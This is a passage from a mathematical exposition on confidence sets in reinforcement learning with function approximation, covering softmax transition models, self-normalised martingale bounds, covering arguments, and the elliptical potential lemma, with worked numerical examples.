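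It is more serious if the true law is not linear in the features at all. A linear MDP restricts which features are possible: since probabilities sum to 1, all feature vectors must lie on a common hyperplane, as Jin and colleagues observe. For the machine this is the line on which the two entries sum to 1. In a mixture model, some feature maps allow no valid law whatever. Suppose that $d = 1$ and that the numbers $P_1(s'\mid s,a)$ add up to 2 for one state-action pair and to 3 for another. Then no weight $\theta$ makes both sums equal to 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logit Function Approximation*, credit Hwang and Oh with the general observation that such features exist, and with proposing a softmax model (also known as multinomial logistic) as a way around it:

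$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{\exp\big(\phi(s'\mid s,a)^\top\theta^\star\big)}{\sum_{\tilde s}\exp\big(\phi(\tilde s\mid s,a)^\top\theta^\star\big)} .$$

The feature map now describes a state, an action and a next state together. The sum runs over the next states reachable from $(s,a)$, so the agent has to know which states these are. Their probabilities are positive and add up to 1 for any $\theta^\star$. For example, if two states are reachable and have scores of 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Li and colleagues compare the model to the last layer of a neural network.

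The agent estimates $\theta^\star$ by maximum likelihood, with a ridge penalty. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\sum_i\sum_{s'}\big(p_i^{s'}(\theta) - y_i^{s'}\big)\,\phi_i^{s'} + \lambda\theta = 0,$$

where $p_i^{s'}(\theta)$ is the predicted probability of $s'$ in transition $i$, and $y_i^{s'}$ is 1 if $s'$ occurred and 0 otherwise. For ridge regression, the corresponding equation was linear and had the solution $\Lambda^{-1}b$. Here $\theta$ appears inside the exponentials and there is no closed form. The agent has to solve the equation iteratively, and each iteration passes through all past data. Li and colleagues put the cost at episode $k$ at order $k$ in storage and $k\log k$ in time.

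They reduce both to a constant per episode by taking a single corrected gradient step for each new transition:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\tilde{\mathcal H}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta),$$

followed by a projection onto the allowed parameters. Here $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood of the new transition, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ is a matrix that accumulates the curvature of past losses. The ridge update has exactly this form, with $\ell(\theta) = \tfrac12(y - x^\top\theta)^2$, $\eta = 1$ and the updated $\Lambda$ in place of $\tilde{\mathcal H}$. For ridge regression the step lands on the exact minimiser, and for softmax it is an approximation, which makes the confidence radius somewhat larger.

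In a softmax model, the amount of information in an observation also depends on the parameter. In ridge regression, each observation adds $xx^\top$ to $\Lambda$, whatever the parameter is. In a softmax model with two reachable states whose features differ by $z$, each observation adds $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the states. This is $0.25\,zz^\top$ when $p = 0.5$ and about $0.01\,zz^\top$ when $p = 0.99$, so a nearly certain transition contributes about 25 times less. The agent doesn't know $p$, so it can only estimate its own widths. The theory therefore assumes a lower bound $\kappa$ on the product of the probabilities of any two reachable next states. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024), which applies the softmax model to tasks that never restart, makes a similar assumption to keep its information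 matrix invertible.

With $U$ reachable next states, $1/\kappa$ is at least $U^2$. Hwang and Oh's original regret bound is proportional to $1/\kappa$, which would cancel the benefit of using features in large state spaces. Li and colleagues removed $\kappa$ from the leading term, which is of order $dH^2\sqrt K$ up to logarithms. In *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs*, Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026) multiply this term by a factor of at most one half that measures how much the optimal value varies between likely next states, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. If the likely next states are all about equally good, errors in their probabilities have little effect on the agent's return, for the same reason that value-targeted regression does not need to distinguish between states of equal value.

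## Confidence sets for the estimated model

The error of a ridge prediction in direction $\phi$ is at most $w\,\bigl(\sqrt\lambda\,\|\theta^\star\| + \|z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}\bigr)$, where $w$ is the prediction's width and $z_n = \sum_{i=1}^n \eta_i x_i$ combines the noise from $n$ observations. An agent that knows a bound on $\|\theta^\star\|$ can bound the first term. The confidence radius $\beta$ then depends on how large the second term can be.

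This would be an easy calculation if someone had fixed all the features in advance. For independent noise with variance at most $R^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_n\|^2_{\Lambda_n^{-1}} \le R^2\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^\top\Lambda_n^{-1}x_i \le R^2 d,$$

because the sum is the trace of $\Lambda_n^{-1}(\Lambda_n - \lambda I)$, whose $d$ eigenvalues are all below 1. The noise term would be around $R\sqrt d$ at most, however much data there is. But an agent that learns while it acts chooses each $x_i$ after seeing the earlier noise, and then this calculation is no longer valid.

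### Why ordinary error bars fail

Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an agent tries it a second time only if the first reward was 1. Its average reward is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The expected average is therefore 3/8, although the true mean is 1/2. The average is biased downward because the agent keeps a low first reward as its final estimate but averages a high one with a second sample. Any agent that abandons actions after poor results has this bias.

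A second problem is that repeated checking makes an error more likely. A 95% interval for the mean of Gaussian data has a 5% chance of excluding the true mean if the sample size is chosen in advance. If an agent recomputes the interval from all its data after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals excludes the true mean is about 19%, and it rises to 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

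*Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that normalising the noise does not remove the problem. If the noise terms $\eta_i = \pm1$ are fair coin flips and the features $x_i$ are single numbers that do not depend on the flips, the ratio $\sum\eta_ix_i/\sqrt{\sum x_i^2}$ exceeds $u$ with probability at most $e^{-u^2/2}$, which is about 0.14 for $u = 2$. But if an agent sets $x_i = 1$ until the ratio exceeds 2 and $x_i = 0$ afterwards, the ratio stays above 2 once it gets there, and the probability that it gets there tends to 1 as the number of rounds grows.

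### Filtrations, martingales and sub-Gaussian noise

A filtration is the growing record of what has happened. Let $\mathcal F_{i-1}$ be everything the agent knows just before the noise $\eta_i$ occurs, including $x_i$. The theory requires only that $\eta_i$ has mean zero given $\mathcal F_{i-1}$. The agent may use the past in any way to choose $x_i$, but it must choose before seeing $\eta_i$. Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2026), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, note that this condition covers both independent features and features that an adversary picks with full knowledge of earlier rounds.

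A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given the record, equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. In a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the current one. The accumulated noise $z_n$ is a vector-valued martingale.

The noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter $R$ if, for every number $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma\eta_i}\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}\big] \le e^{\gamma^2R^2/2}.$$

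Gaussian noise with standard deviation $R$ satisfies this condition with equality, so the condition requires the noise to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Mean-zero noise within an interval of length $\ell$ satisfies it with $R = \ell/2$. The value of the next state lies between 0 and $H$, so the agent can take $R = H/2$ when that value is the regression target.

### The self-normalised bound

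Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $n \ge 0$ at once,

$$\|z_n\|^2_{\Lambda_n^{-1}} \le 2R^2\log\!\left(\frac{\det(\Lambda_n)^{1/2}\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}\right).$$

The bound is called self-normalised because the matrix $\Lambda_n$, which normalises the noise, contains the same features that multiply the noise. Chugg and Ramdas (2026), in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration*, credit de la Peña and coauthors with a much earlier bound of this kind. The 2011 proof is short and self-contained.

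Dividing the noise by $R$ reduces the problem to $R = 1$. Fix any vector $g$ and define

$$M_n(g) = \prod_{i=1}^n \exp\!\Big(\eta_i\,g^\top x_i - \tfrac12(g^\top x_i)^2\Big) = \exp\!\Big(g^\top z_n - \tfrac12\,g^\top G_n\,g\Big), \qquad G_n = \sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top.$$

The record $\mathcal F_{i-1}$ determines $g^\top x_i$, so we can set $\gamma = g^\top x_i$ in the sub-Gaussian condition. This shows that the $i$-th factor of $M_n(g)$ has conditional mean at most 1, so $M_n(g)$ is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets, at fair or unfavorable odds, that the noise will point along $g$.

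If the gambler had known the noise, the most profitable bet would have been $g = G_n^{-1}z_n$ (when the inverse exists), with wealth $\exp(\frac12\|z_n\|^2_{G_n^{-1}})$. Nobody can place that bet, because it depends on noise that has not yet occurred. The proof spreads the initial wealth over all directions instead, by drawing $g$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\lambda^{-1}I$, independently of everything else. The average wealth is

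$$\bar M_n = \frac{\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\int \exp\!\Big(g^\top z_n - \tfrac12\,g^\top G_n\,g - \tfrac\lambda2\|g\|^2\Big)\,dg .$$

An average of supermartingales that start at 1 is also a supermartingale that starts at 1, so $\mathbb{E}\,\bar M_n \le 1$.

The two quadratic terms combine into $-\frac12g^\top\Lambda_ng$. Completing the square turns the exponent into

$$\tfrac12\|z_n\|^2_{\Lambda_n^{-1}} - \tfrac12\|g - \Lambda_n^{-1}z_n\|^2_{\Lambda_n}.$$

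The first part does not depend on $g$. The second integrates to $(2\pi)^{d/2}\det(\Lambda_n)^{-1/2}$, like any Gaussian, and so

$$\bar M_n = \left(\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det(\Lambda_n)}\right)^{1/2}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac12\|z_n\|^2_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}\Big).$$

The determinant ratio accounts for the wealth lost by not knowing the best bet. With more data, the range of bets that would have done well is narrower, so a smaller share of the initial wealth went to them.

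By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Applying this to $\bar M_n$ and taking logarithms gives the bound for a single $n$ fixed in advance.

To cover all $n$, let $\tau$ be the first round in which $\bar M_n$ exceeds $1/\delta$, with $\tau = \infty$ if there is none. This is a stopping time because the record up to round $n$ determines whether $\tau = n$. A gambler who stops betting at such a time still cannot expect to profit, so the wealth at round $\min(\tau, N)$ has mean at most 1 for every $N$. If $\tau \le N$, that wealth exceeds $1/\delta$, so by Markov's inequality the probability that $\tau \le N$ is at most $\delta$. Since this is true for every $N$, the bound holds for all $n$ simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues use the general form of this argument,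 Ville's inequality, which they describe as a time-uniform version of Markov's inequality.

The preprint gives the exponent of $\det(\lambda I)$ as $+\frac12$ instead of $-\frac12$ in the corollary that covers all $n$ and in the prediction bound that follows from it. The error is easy to miss because the two versions agree when $\lambda = 1$. With $d = 2$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and no data, the misprinted formula gives an upper bound of $2R^2\log 0.2$ on a squared length, which is impossible because the bound is negative. The proof has the correct sign, and so do the slides for *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), by the same three researchers.

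### The confidence radius

Suppose the agent knows a number $S$ with $\|\theta^\star\| \le S$. Substituting the self-normalised bound into the prediction error gives the confidence radius

$$\beta = R\sqrt{2\log\!\left(\frac{\det(\Lambda)^{1/2}\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}\right)} + \sqrt\lambda\,S .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction $\phi^\top\hat\theta$ is within $\beta w$ of $\phi^\top\theta^\star$, at all times and in all directions simultaneously. Putting $\phi = \Lambda(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$ into this statement and dividing both sides by $\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Lambda$ gives

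$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Lambda \le \beta,$$

so $\theta^\star$ lies in the ellipsoid of radius $\beta$ around the estimate. The agent can therefore pick whichever $\phi$ looks best after seeing the data, and the error bound for that $\phi$ still holds.

Take the owner who has repaired a good machine 24 times and run a broken one 3 times, and who regresses the day-two values 1, 0.5 and 0. These values lie between 0 and 1, so $R = 0.5$. The true parameter $(0.9, 0.2)$ has length 0.92, so $S = 1$ is a valid bound. With $\lambda = 1$, the determinant of $\Lambda$ is $25\times4 = 100$. For $\delta = 0.05$,

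$$\beta = 0.5\sqrt{2\log(10/0.05)} + 1 \approx 1.63 + 1 = 2.63 .$$

| $\lambda$ | Noise part | Shrinkage part | $\beta$ | Error bound, repairing a good machine | Error bound, running a broken one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 0.32 | 2.25 | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 2.63 | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 3.16 | 4.53 | 0.78 | 1.26 |

After three runs of the broken machine, the bound is still useless, because we already know that the true value lies between 0 and 1. The bound for the 24 repairs is also loose compared with a textbook 95% interval for 24 observations fixed in advance, which would be at most $\pm0.20$. With a hundred times as many observations of each kind and $\lambda = 1$, $\beta$ rises only to 3.21 while the widths fall by a factor of about ten, so the error bounds shrink to 0.07 for the repairs and 0.18 for the runs.

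These radii were a large improvement in 2011. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote an earlier radius by Dani, Hayes and Kakade, which contains the term $R\sqrt{128\,d\log n\,\log(n^2/\delta)}$. This term is about 45 for the 27 observations above.

The growth of $\beta$ depends on $\log\det\Lambda$, which is at most of order $d\log n$ for features of bounded length (the proof is given with the elliptical potential lemma). The radius is thus of order $R\sqrt{d\log n}$, so adaptive data makes it larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ than the $R\sqrt d$ for features fixed in advance. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that some logarithmic factor is unavoidable. In one dimension, their bound has the further advantage of depending on how often the agent has tried an action. The standard alternative adds up failure probabilities over all rounds, so it depends on the total number of rounds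 and keeps widening while the agent is not trying the action.

### Confidence sets for matrices

Some transition models have an unknown matrix in place of the vector $\theta^\star$. MatrixRL, the algorithm of Yang and Wang, estimates a $d\times d'$ core matrix $M$ and uses the confidence set

$$\|\Lambda^{1/2}(M-\hat M)\|_F \le \beta .$$

(They write $\beta_n$ for the squared radius.) For any $M$ in this set, the vector $\phi^\top(M-\hat M)$ has length at most $\beta w$. To plan, the agent multiplies $\phi^\top\hat M$ by $v = \sum_{s'}\psi(s')V(s')$, so the error in the expected next value is at most $\beta w\|v\|$. For the machine, $\psi$ is $(4,0)$, $(1,2)$ and $(0,3)$ in the three states, and $v$ is $(4.5, 1)$.

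With many features, $\|v\|$ can be much larger than the largest entry of $v$. Yang and Wang therefore give a second confidence set, based on the 2,1-norm, that requires only a bound on the entries of $v$. This norm is the sum of the column lengths of $\Lambda^{1/2}(M-\hat M)$, which is at most $\sqrt{d'}$ times the Frobenius norm. Their definition sums the row lengths instead, giving a factor of $\sqrt d$, but the inequality they apply it to holds only with columns. The two factors are equal when $d' = d$.

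Yang and Wang track how the squared Frobenius error changes with each observation. Each observation increases it by at most a mean-zero term plus $\|\eta\|^2w^2/(1+w^2)$, where $\eta$ is now the vector of noise in the target. Freedman's inequality, which bounds sums of martingale differences through their variances, controls the mean-zero terms. The resulting radius is of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithms and depends on the norm of the noise vector, not on the number of columns. Applying the self-normalised bound to each column of $M$ separately and adding the squared radii would make $\beta$ grow with $\sqrt{d'}$.

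For vector states with Gaussian noise, $s' = W\phi(s,a)+\varepsilon$, a spectral-norm ball is more economical:

$$\|(W-\hat W)\Lambda^{1/2}\|_2 \le \beta .$$

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector, so the predicted mean of the next state is off by at most $\beta w$ in length. To find $\beta$, pick a unit vector $u$ in the $m$-dimensional state space. The component $u^\top s'$ follows an ordinary linear model with noise $\sigma$, and the self-normalised bound applies to it. A set of $5^m$ unit vectors is enough to come within distance $1/2$ of every unit vector, and the spectral norm is at most twice the largest value over this set. Giving each of these vectors a failure probability of $\delta/5^m$ yields

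$$\beta = 2\sigma\sqrt{2\log\!\left(\frac{\det(\Lambda)^{1/2}\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}\right) + 2m\log5} \;+\; \sqrt\lambda\,\|W\|_2 .$$

The squared radius grows with $d + m$, up to logarithmic factors. A Frobenius ball built row by row has a squared radius that grows with $dm$, because it adds up $m$ separate squared radii. For a robot with $m = 12$ state variables and $d = 100$ features, $d + m$ is 112 and $dm$ is 1,200.

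### When the target depends on the same data

In a linear MDP, the agent regresses $V(s'_i)$ on $\phi_i$, with noise $\eta_i = V(s'_i) - [PV](s_i,a_i)$. This noise has mean zero if $V$ was fixed before $s'_i$ occurred. The day-two values of the machine satisfy this condition because day two is the last day and the rewards are known. At earlier steps of a longer episode, the agent computes $V$ by regression from what happened after it reached the states $s'_i$. $V$ then depends on those states, so the noise need not have mean zero and the self-normalised bound does not apply.

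Jin and colleagues solve this with a covering argument. Every value function that their algorithm can produce has the form

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\max_a\; \omega^\top\phi(s,a) + \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top A\,\phi(s,a)}\,,\; H\Big\}, \qquad A = \beta^2\Lambda^{-1},$$

where $\omega$ is the vector of regression weights and the square root is the exploration bonus. One can therefore write down, before any data arrive, a finite list of $N$ functions such that every possible $V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of one on the list. Each listed function is fixed, so the self-normalised bound applies to it. With a failure probability of $\delta/N$ for each, the bound holds for the whole list with probability at least $1-\delta$, including whichever function turns out to be closest to the agent's $V$. After $k$ episodes, the noise for the agent's $V$ satisfies

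$$\|z_k\|^2_{\Lambda^{-1}} \le 4H^2\left[\frac d2\log\frac{k+\lambda}{\lambda} + \log\frac N\delta\right] + \frac{8k^2\varepsilon^2}{\lambda},$$

where the last term accounts for the distance between $V$ and the list.

It remains to count the list. Covering a ball of radius $r$ in $p$ dimensions to within $\varepsilon$ takes at most $(1+2r/\varepsilon)^p$ points. The weights $\omega$ have $d$ dimensions and the matrix $A$ has $d^2$. The matrix needs a finer grid, because $A$ appears under a square root and an error of $\varepsilon^2$ in it can change the bonus by $\varepsilon$. Jin and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and choose $\varepsilon = dH/k$. With $B$ for the largest possible $\beta$, their count then comes to

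$$\log N \le d\log\!\Big(1+8k^{3/2}/\sqrt d\Big) + d^2\log\!\Big(1+8k^2B^2/(d^{3/2}H^2)\Big),$$

and the last term of the noise bound equals $8d^2H^2$. The squared noise is then of order $d^2H^2$ up to logarithms, and the radius is of order $dH$. For a value function fixed in advance it would have been $\sqrt d\,H$. The extra $\sqrt d$ comes from the bonus, whose matrix has $d^2$ entries to cover.

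The radius $\beta$ appears on both sides of this argument, since the bonus contains $\beta$ and $\beta$ has to cover the noise. A valid $\beta$ still exists because $B$ enters only through a logarithm. Jin and colleagues set $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dT/\delta)}$ and show that this covers the noise when the constant $c$ is large enough.

The constants are large. Take $d = 10$, $H = 10$, $k = K = 1{,}000$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for which $c = 3$ is enough and $\beta$ is about 1,170. In units of $4H^2$, the contributions to the squared noise are:

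| Contribution | Size |
|---|---|
| Noise for a fixed value function | 38 |
| Covering the weights $\omega$ | 113 |
| Covering the bonus matrix $A$ | 2,196 |
| Distance to the nearest listed function | 200 |

The square root of the total is about eight times what it would be for a fixed value function. Since no value exceeds 10, a bonus of $1{,}170\,w$ is uninformative until $w$ falls below 0.0085. For a feature vector of length 1, this takes about 14,000 observations in its direction, but the agent has only 1,000 in total. At this scale, the covering argument still guarantees a growth rate, but the error bars it gives are too wide to be useful.

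Linear mixture models need no covering argument. Their parameter $\theta^\star$ is the same for every value function, and each regression target stays fixed at $V_k(s')$, where the agent computed $V_k$ before it saw $s'$. The noise $V_k(s') - X^\top\theta^\star$ therefore has mean zero given the record, so the self-normalised bound applies directly with $R = H/2$ and gives a radius of order $\sqrt d\,H$. MatrixRL needs no covering either, because its targets $\psi(s')^\top K_\psi^{-1}$ do not involve a value function.

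All of these sets require the transition law to be exactly linear. If it is only approximately linear, the approximation errors do not average out as noise does. Jin and colleagues show that errors of at most $b$ in each target can shift a prediction by up to $b\sqrt{dk}\,w$. For a law within $\zeta$ of a linear one, they therefore add a term of order $\zeta H\sqrt{dk}$ to the radius. The widths shrink at best like $1/\sqrt k$, which only cancels the $\sqrt k$ in this term, so its contribution to the error bound does not vanish as $k$ grows.

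### Noise with low variance or heavy tails

The sub-Gaussian parameter reflects the range of the noise and not its actual variance. An outcome that is 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but an agent that knows only the range has to use $R = 0.5$. Bernstein-type bounds use the variance. (Regression that weights observations by their variance exploits such bounds further.)

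*A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales* (Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub, 2025) normalises the noise by $Q_n = \sum_i\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2\mid\mathcal F_{i-1}]\,x_ix_i^\top$, which weights each observation by its conditional variance. This is the natural matrix for logistic regression, where an outcome with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to the information about the parameter, as in the softmax model. Converting the sub-Gaussian bound to this normalisation multiplies it by about 10 at $p = 0.99$.

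For noise between $-1$ and 1, features of length at most 1 and any fixed $\lambda \ge 1$, their bound states that with probability at least $1-2e^{-y}$, for all $n$,

$$\|z_n\|_{(Q_n+\lambda I)^{-1}} \le \sqrt\lambda + \frac{78\gamma_n+4y}{\sqrt\lambda} + \sqrt{18\gamma_n+6y}, \qquad \gamma_n = \tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\det(\lambda I)} .$$

If $\lambda$ is of the same order as $\gamma_n$, the right side is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ for fixed $y$, like the sub-Gaussian bound. The proof applies an older, dimension-dependent Bernstein bound to the few directions in which the agent has collected much data, and the sub-Gaussian bound to the rest. The stated constants are too large for small problems. With the 27 machine observations, $\lambda = 1$ and 95% confidence, the right side is about 203, while the sub-Gaussian bound with $R = 1$ is 3.3 in its own norm. Akhavan and colleagues note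 that a longer statement would allow much smaller constants. They also report that concurrent bounds by Metelli and colleagues and by Chugg and Ramdas are sharper, because those bounds also use $Q_n$ instead of the unweighted matrix inside the determinant.

Martinez-Taboada and colleagues allow unbounded noise whose moments satisfy $\mathbb{E}|\eta|^j \le \frac12\,j!\,b^{j-2}\sigma^2$ for all $j \ge 2$, which includes tails heavier than Gaussian. Averaging over Gaussian bets no longer gives a closed formula here, so they work with the length of the normalised noise directly. They show that

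$$\cosh\!\big(\gamma\|z_n\|_{\Lambda_n^{-1}}\big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2}{2(1-\gamma b)}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{w_i^2}{1+w_i^2}\Big)$$

is a supermartingale for $0 < \gamma < 1/b$, where $w_i$ is the width of $x_i$ just before observation $i$. Ville's inequality and the best choice of $\gamma$ give a bound of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2D\log(2/\delta)} + b\log(2/\delta),$$

where $D$ is an upper limit on the sum. The agent has to choose $\gamma$ and hence $D$ in advance. Chugg and Ramdas point out two drawbacks of this approach, the need for such a limit and the fact that $D$ and $\log(1/\delta)$ multiply each other, whereas in the sub-Gaussian bound the corresponding terms add. They add that it nevertheless beats their own bound in some regimes.

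Chugg and Ramdas treat an even wider class by replacing $\gamma^2/2$ in the sub-Gaussian condition with a general function $\psi(\gamma)$. Their method recovers the 2011 bound exactly in the sub-Gaussian case. It also gives an empirical Bernstein bound, for which the agent estimates the variance from the data instead of knowing it beforehand.

All three papers call their bounds dimension-free. Chugg and Ramdas define this as having no separate factor of $d$, which the 2011 bound already satisfies. The bounds can still depend on $d$ through the determinant, since $\log\det$ grows like $d\log n$ if the agent explores every direction. But if an agent has a million features and its data lie in only three directions, the $\log\det$ term is of order $3\log n$. The bounds remain meaningful even with infinitely many features.

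### The link to online regression

In online regression, a forecaster sees $x_i$, predicts a number $\hat y_i$, and then sees the outcome $y_i$, with no assumption about where the outcomes come from. Its regret is its total squared error minus that of the best fixed $\theta$ in hindsight. If the outcomes are pure noise, $y_i = \eta_i$, the best forecast is always zero. Completing the square shows how much a ridge fit in hindsight improves on it:

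$$\sum_i\eta_i^2 - \min_\theta\Big\{\sum_i(\eta_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2\Big\} = \|z_n\|^2_{\Lambda_n^{-1}} .$$

The squared noise term in the confidence radius therefore equals the amount by which a linear model can overfit pure noise. Chen and colleagues use the version without the penalty. This version implies that no forecaster can have worst-case regret below the largest expected value of the normalised noise. Rakhlin and Sridharan proved that some forecaster has regret at most four times that quantity in dimension $d+1$.

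A forecaster with low regret also yields a confidence set. This is the idea of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2012), in *Online-to-Confidence-Set Conversions and Application to Sparse Stochastic Bandits*. If $y_i = x_i^\top\theta^\star+\eta_i$ and the forecaster's regret against $\theta^\star$ is at most $\rho$, expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_i(\hat y_i - x_i^\top\theta^\star)^2 \le \rho + 2\sum_i\eta_i\,(\hat y_i - x_i^\top\theta^\star).$$

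The last sum is a one-dimensional martingale, and the self-normalised bound with $d = 1$ controls it. Therefore, $\theta^\star$ must be one of the parameters whose predictions stay close to the forecaster's. A forecaster that exploits extra structure, such as most entries of $\theta^\star$ being zero, has lower regret than ridge regression and so gives a smaller confidence set.

Chen and colleagues used the connection to settle whether the penalty $\lambda$ is necessary. Without it, rescaling all features leaves the normalised noise unchanged, which suggests a bound that does not depend on their scale. In one dimension they prove such a bound, of order $\log n$, on the expected square of this noise, with no assumptions about the features. In two or more dimensions no nontrivial bound of this kind exists, even if the features have length at most 1. An agent with several features therefore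 needs either a penalty or some restriction on how its features arise. One such restriction, given by Chen and colleagues, is that the distribution of each new feature vector, given the past, has a bounded density relative to a fixed reference distribution.

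## The elliptical potential lemma and its proof

Each prediction error is at most $\beta$ times a width, so the total error over many rounds depends on the sum of the widths. The elliptical potential lemma bounds this sum. Its second half also gives the bound on $\log\det\Lambda$ that determined how fast the confidence radius grows.

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be vectors of $d$ numbers with length at most $L$. Start from $\Lambda_0 = \lambda I$, set $\Lambda_i = \Lambda_{i-1} + x_ix_i^\top$, and let $w_i$ be the width of $x_i$ just before the agent observes it, so that $w_i^2 = x_i^\top\Lambda_{i-1}^{-1}x_i$. Then

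$$\sum_{i=1}^n \min(1, w_i^2) \;\le\; 2\log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\det\Lambda_0} \;\le\; 2d\log\!\Big(1+\frac{nL^2}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

If every width stayed at 1 or above, the left side would be $n$. The right side grows only logarithmically in $n$, so most of the widths must become small.

The lemma is deterministic. It holds for every list of bounded vectors, however they were chosen, and does not involve the outcomes $y_i$. Brantley and Kakade, in their Harvard course slides *Linear Bandits*, describe the bound as independent of the algorithm's choices. The confidence set, by contrast, depends on assumptions about the noise and can fail with probability $\delta$.

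Suppose, for example, that $d = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and that an opponent always picks a unit vector with the largest possible width. After the first vector, the widest direction is the one perpendicular to it. After the second, $\Lambda$ is $2I$ and all directions have equal width again. The squared widths are therefore $1, 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac13$ and so on, which sum to 9.0 after 100 rounds, compared with the bound of 15.7.

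### The proof

The first step is to find what one observation does to the determinant. Let $v = \Lambda_{i-1}^{-1/2}x_i$, a vector with squared length $w_i^2$. Then

$$\Lambda_i = \Lambda_{i-1} + x_ix_i^\top = \Lambda_{i-1}^{1/2}\,(I + vv^\top)\,\Lambda_{i-1}^{1/2}.$$

The matrix $I + vv^\top$ multiplies $v$ by $1 + w_i^2$ and leaves every vector perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Its eigenvalues are therefore $1 + w_i^2$ once and 1 for the remaining $d-1$ directions, so its determinant is $1 + w_i^2$. Since the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants,

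$$\det\Lambda_i = (1+w_i^2)\,\det\Lambda_{i-1}.$$

Multiplying these equations over all rounds and taking logarithms gives an exact identity:

$$\log\frac{\det\Lambda_n}{\det\Lambda_0} = \sum_{i=1}^n\log(1+w_i^2).$$

To compare the right side with the squared widths, we first show that $u \le 2\log(1+u)$ for $u$ between 0 and 1. Both sides are 0 at $u = 0$, and the slope of the right side, $2/(1+u)$, is at least 1 on this interval. For $u > 1$, we have $2\log(1+u) > 2\log 2 \approx 1.39 > 1$. Hence $\min(1,u) \le 2\log(1+u)$ for every $u \ge 0$. Setting $u = w_i^2$ and summing proves the first inequality.

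The second inequality limits how large the determinant can become. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, and each observation adds $\|x_i\|^2$ to it, so the trace of $\Lambda_n$ is at most $d\lambda + nL^2$. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product of $d$ positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are all equal, so

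$$\det\Lambda_n \le \Big(\lambda + \frac{nL^2}{d}\Big)^d .$$

Dividing by $\det\Lambda_0 = \lambda^d$ and taking logarithms completes the proof.

We can check this on the ridge regression example with $\lambda = 1$ and features $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The squared widths are $1$, $\tfrac12$, $1$ and $\tfrac56$, so the predicted determinant is $2\times\tfrac32\times2\times\tfrac{11}6 = 11$, which matches the determinant of the final matrix $\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$. The squared widths sum to 3.33, which is below both the first bound, $2\log11 \approx 4.80$, and the second, which is $4\log5 \approx 6.44$ with $L^2 = 2$.

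The bound on the lengths is needed only for the second inequality. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) also allows any positive definite matrix in place of $\lambda I$ in the first inequality, so the agent can start from a matrix that includes earlier data. In the other direction, $\log(1+u) \le u$ implies that the squared widths sum to at least $\log(\det\Lambda_n/\det\Lambda_0)$. When no width exceeds 1, the sum is therefore between this logarithm and twice its value.

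### Volume

The feature vectors whose width is at most 1 form an ellipsoid. Its half-axes have lengths equal to the square roots of the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$, so its volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\det\Lambda}$. A vector of width $w > 1$ lies outside this ellipsoid, in a direction about which the agent has little data. Once the agent observes the vector, its width falls below 1, so the ellipsoid stretches to include it. The volume grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+w^2}$, which is more than $\sqrt2$.

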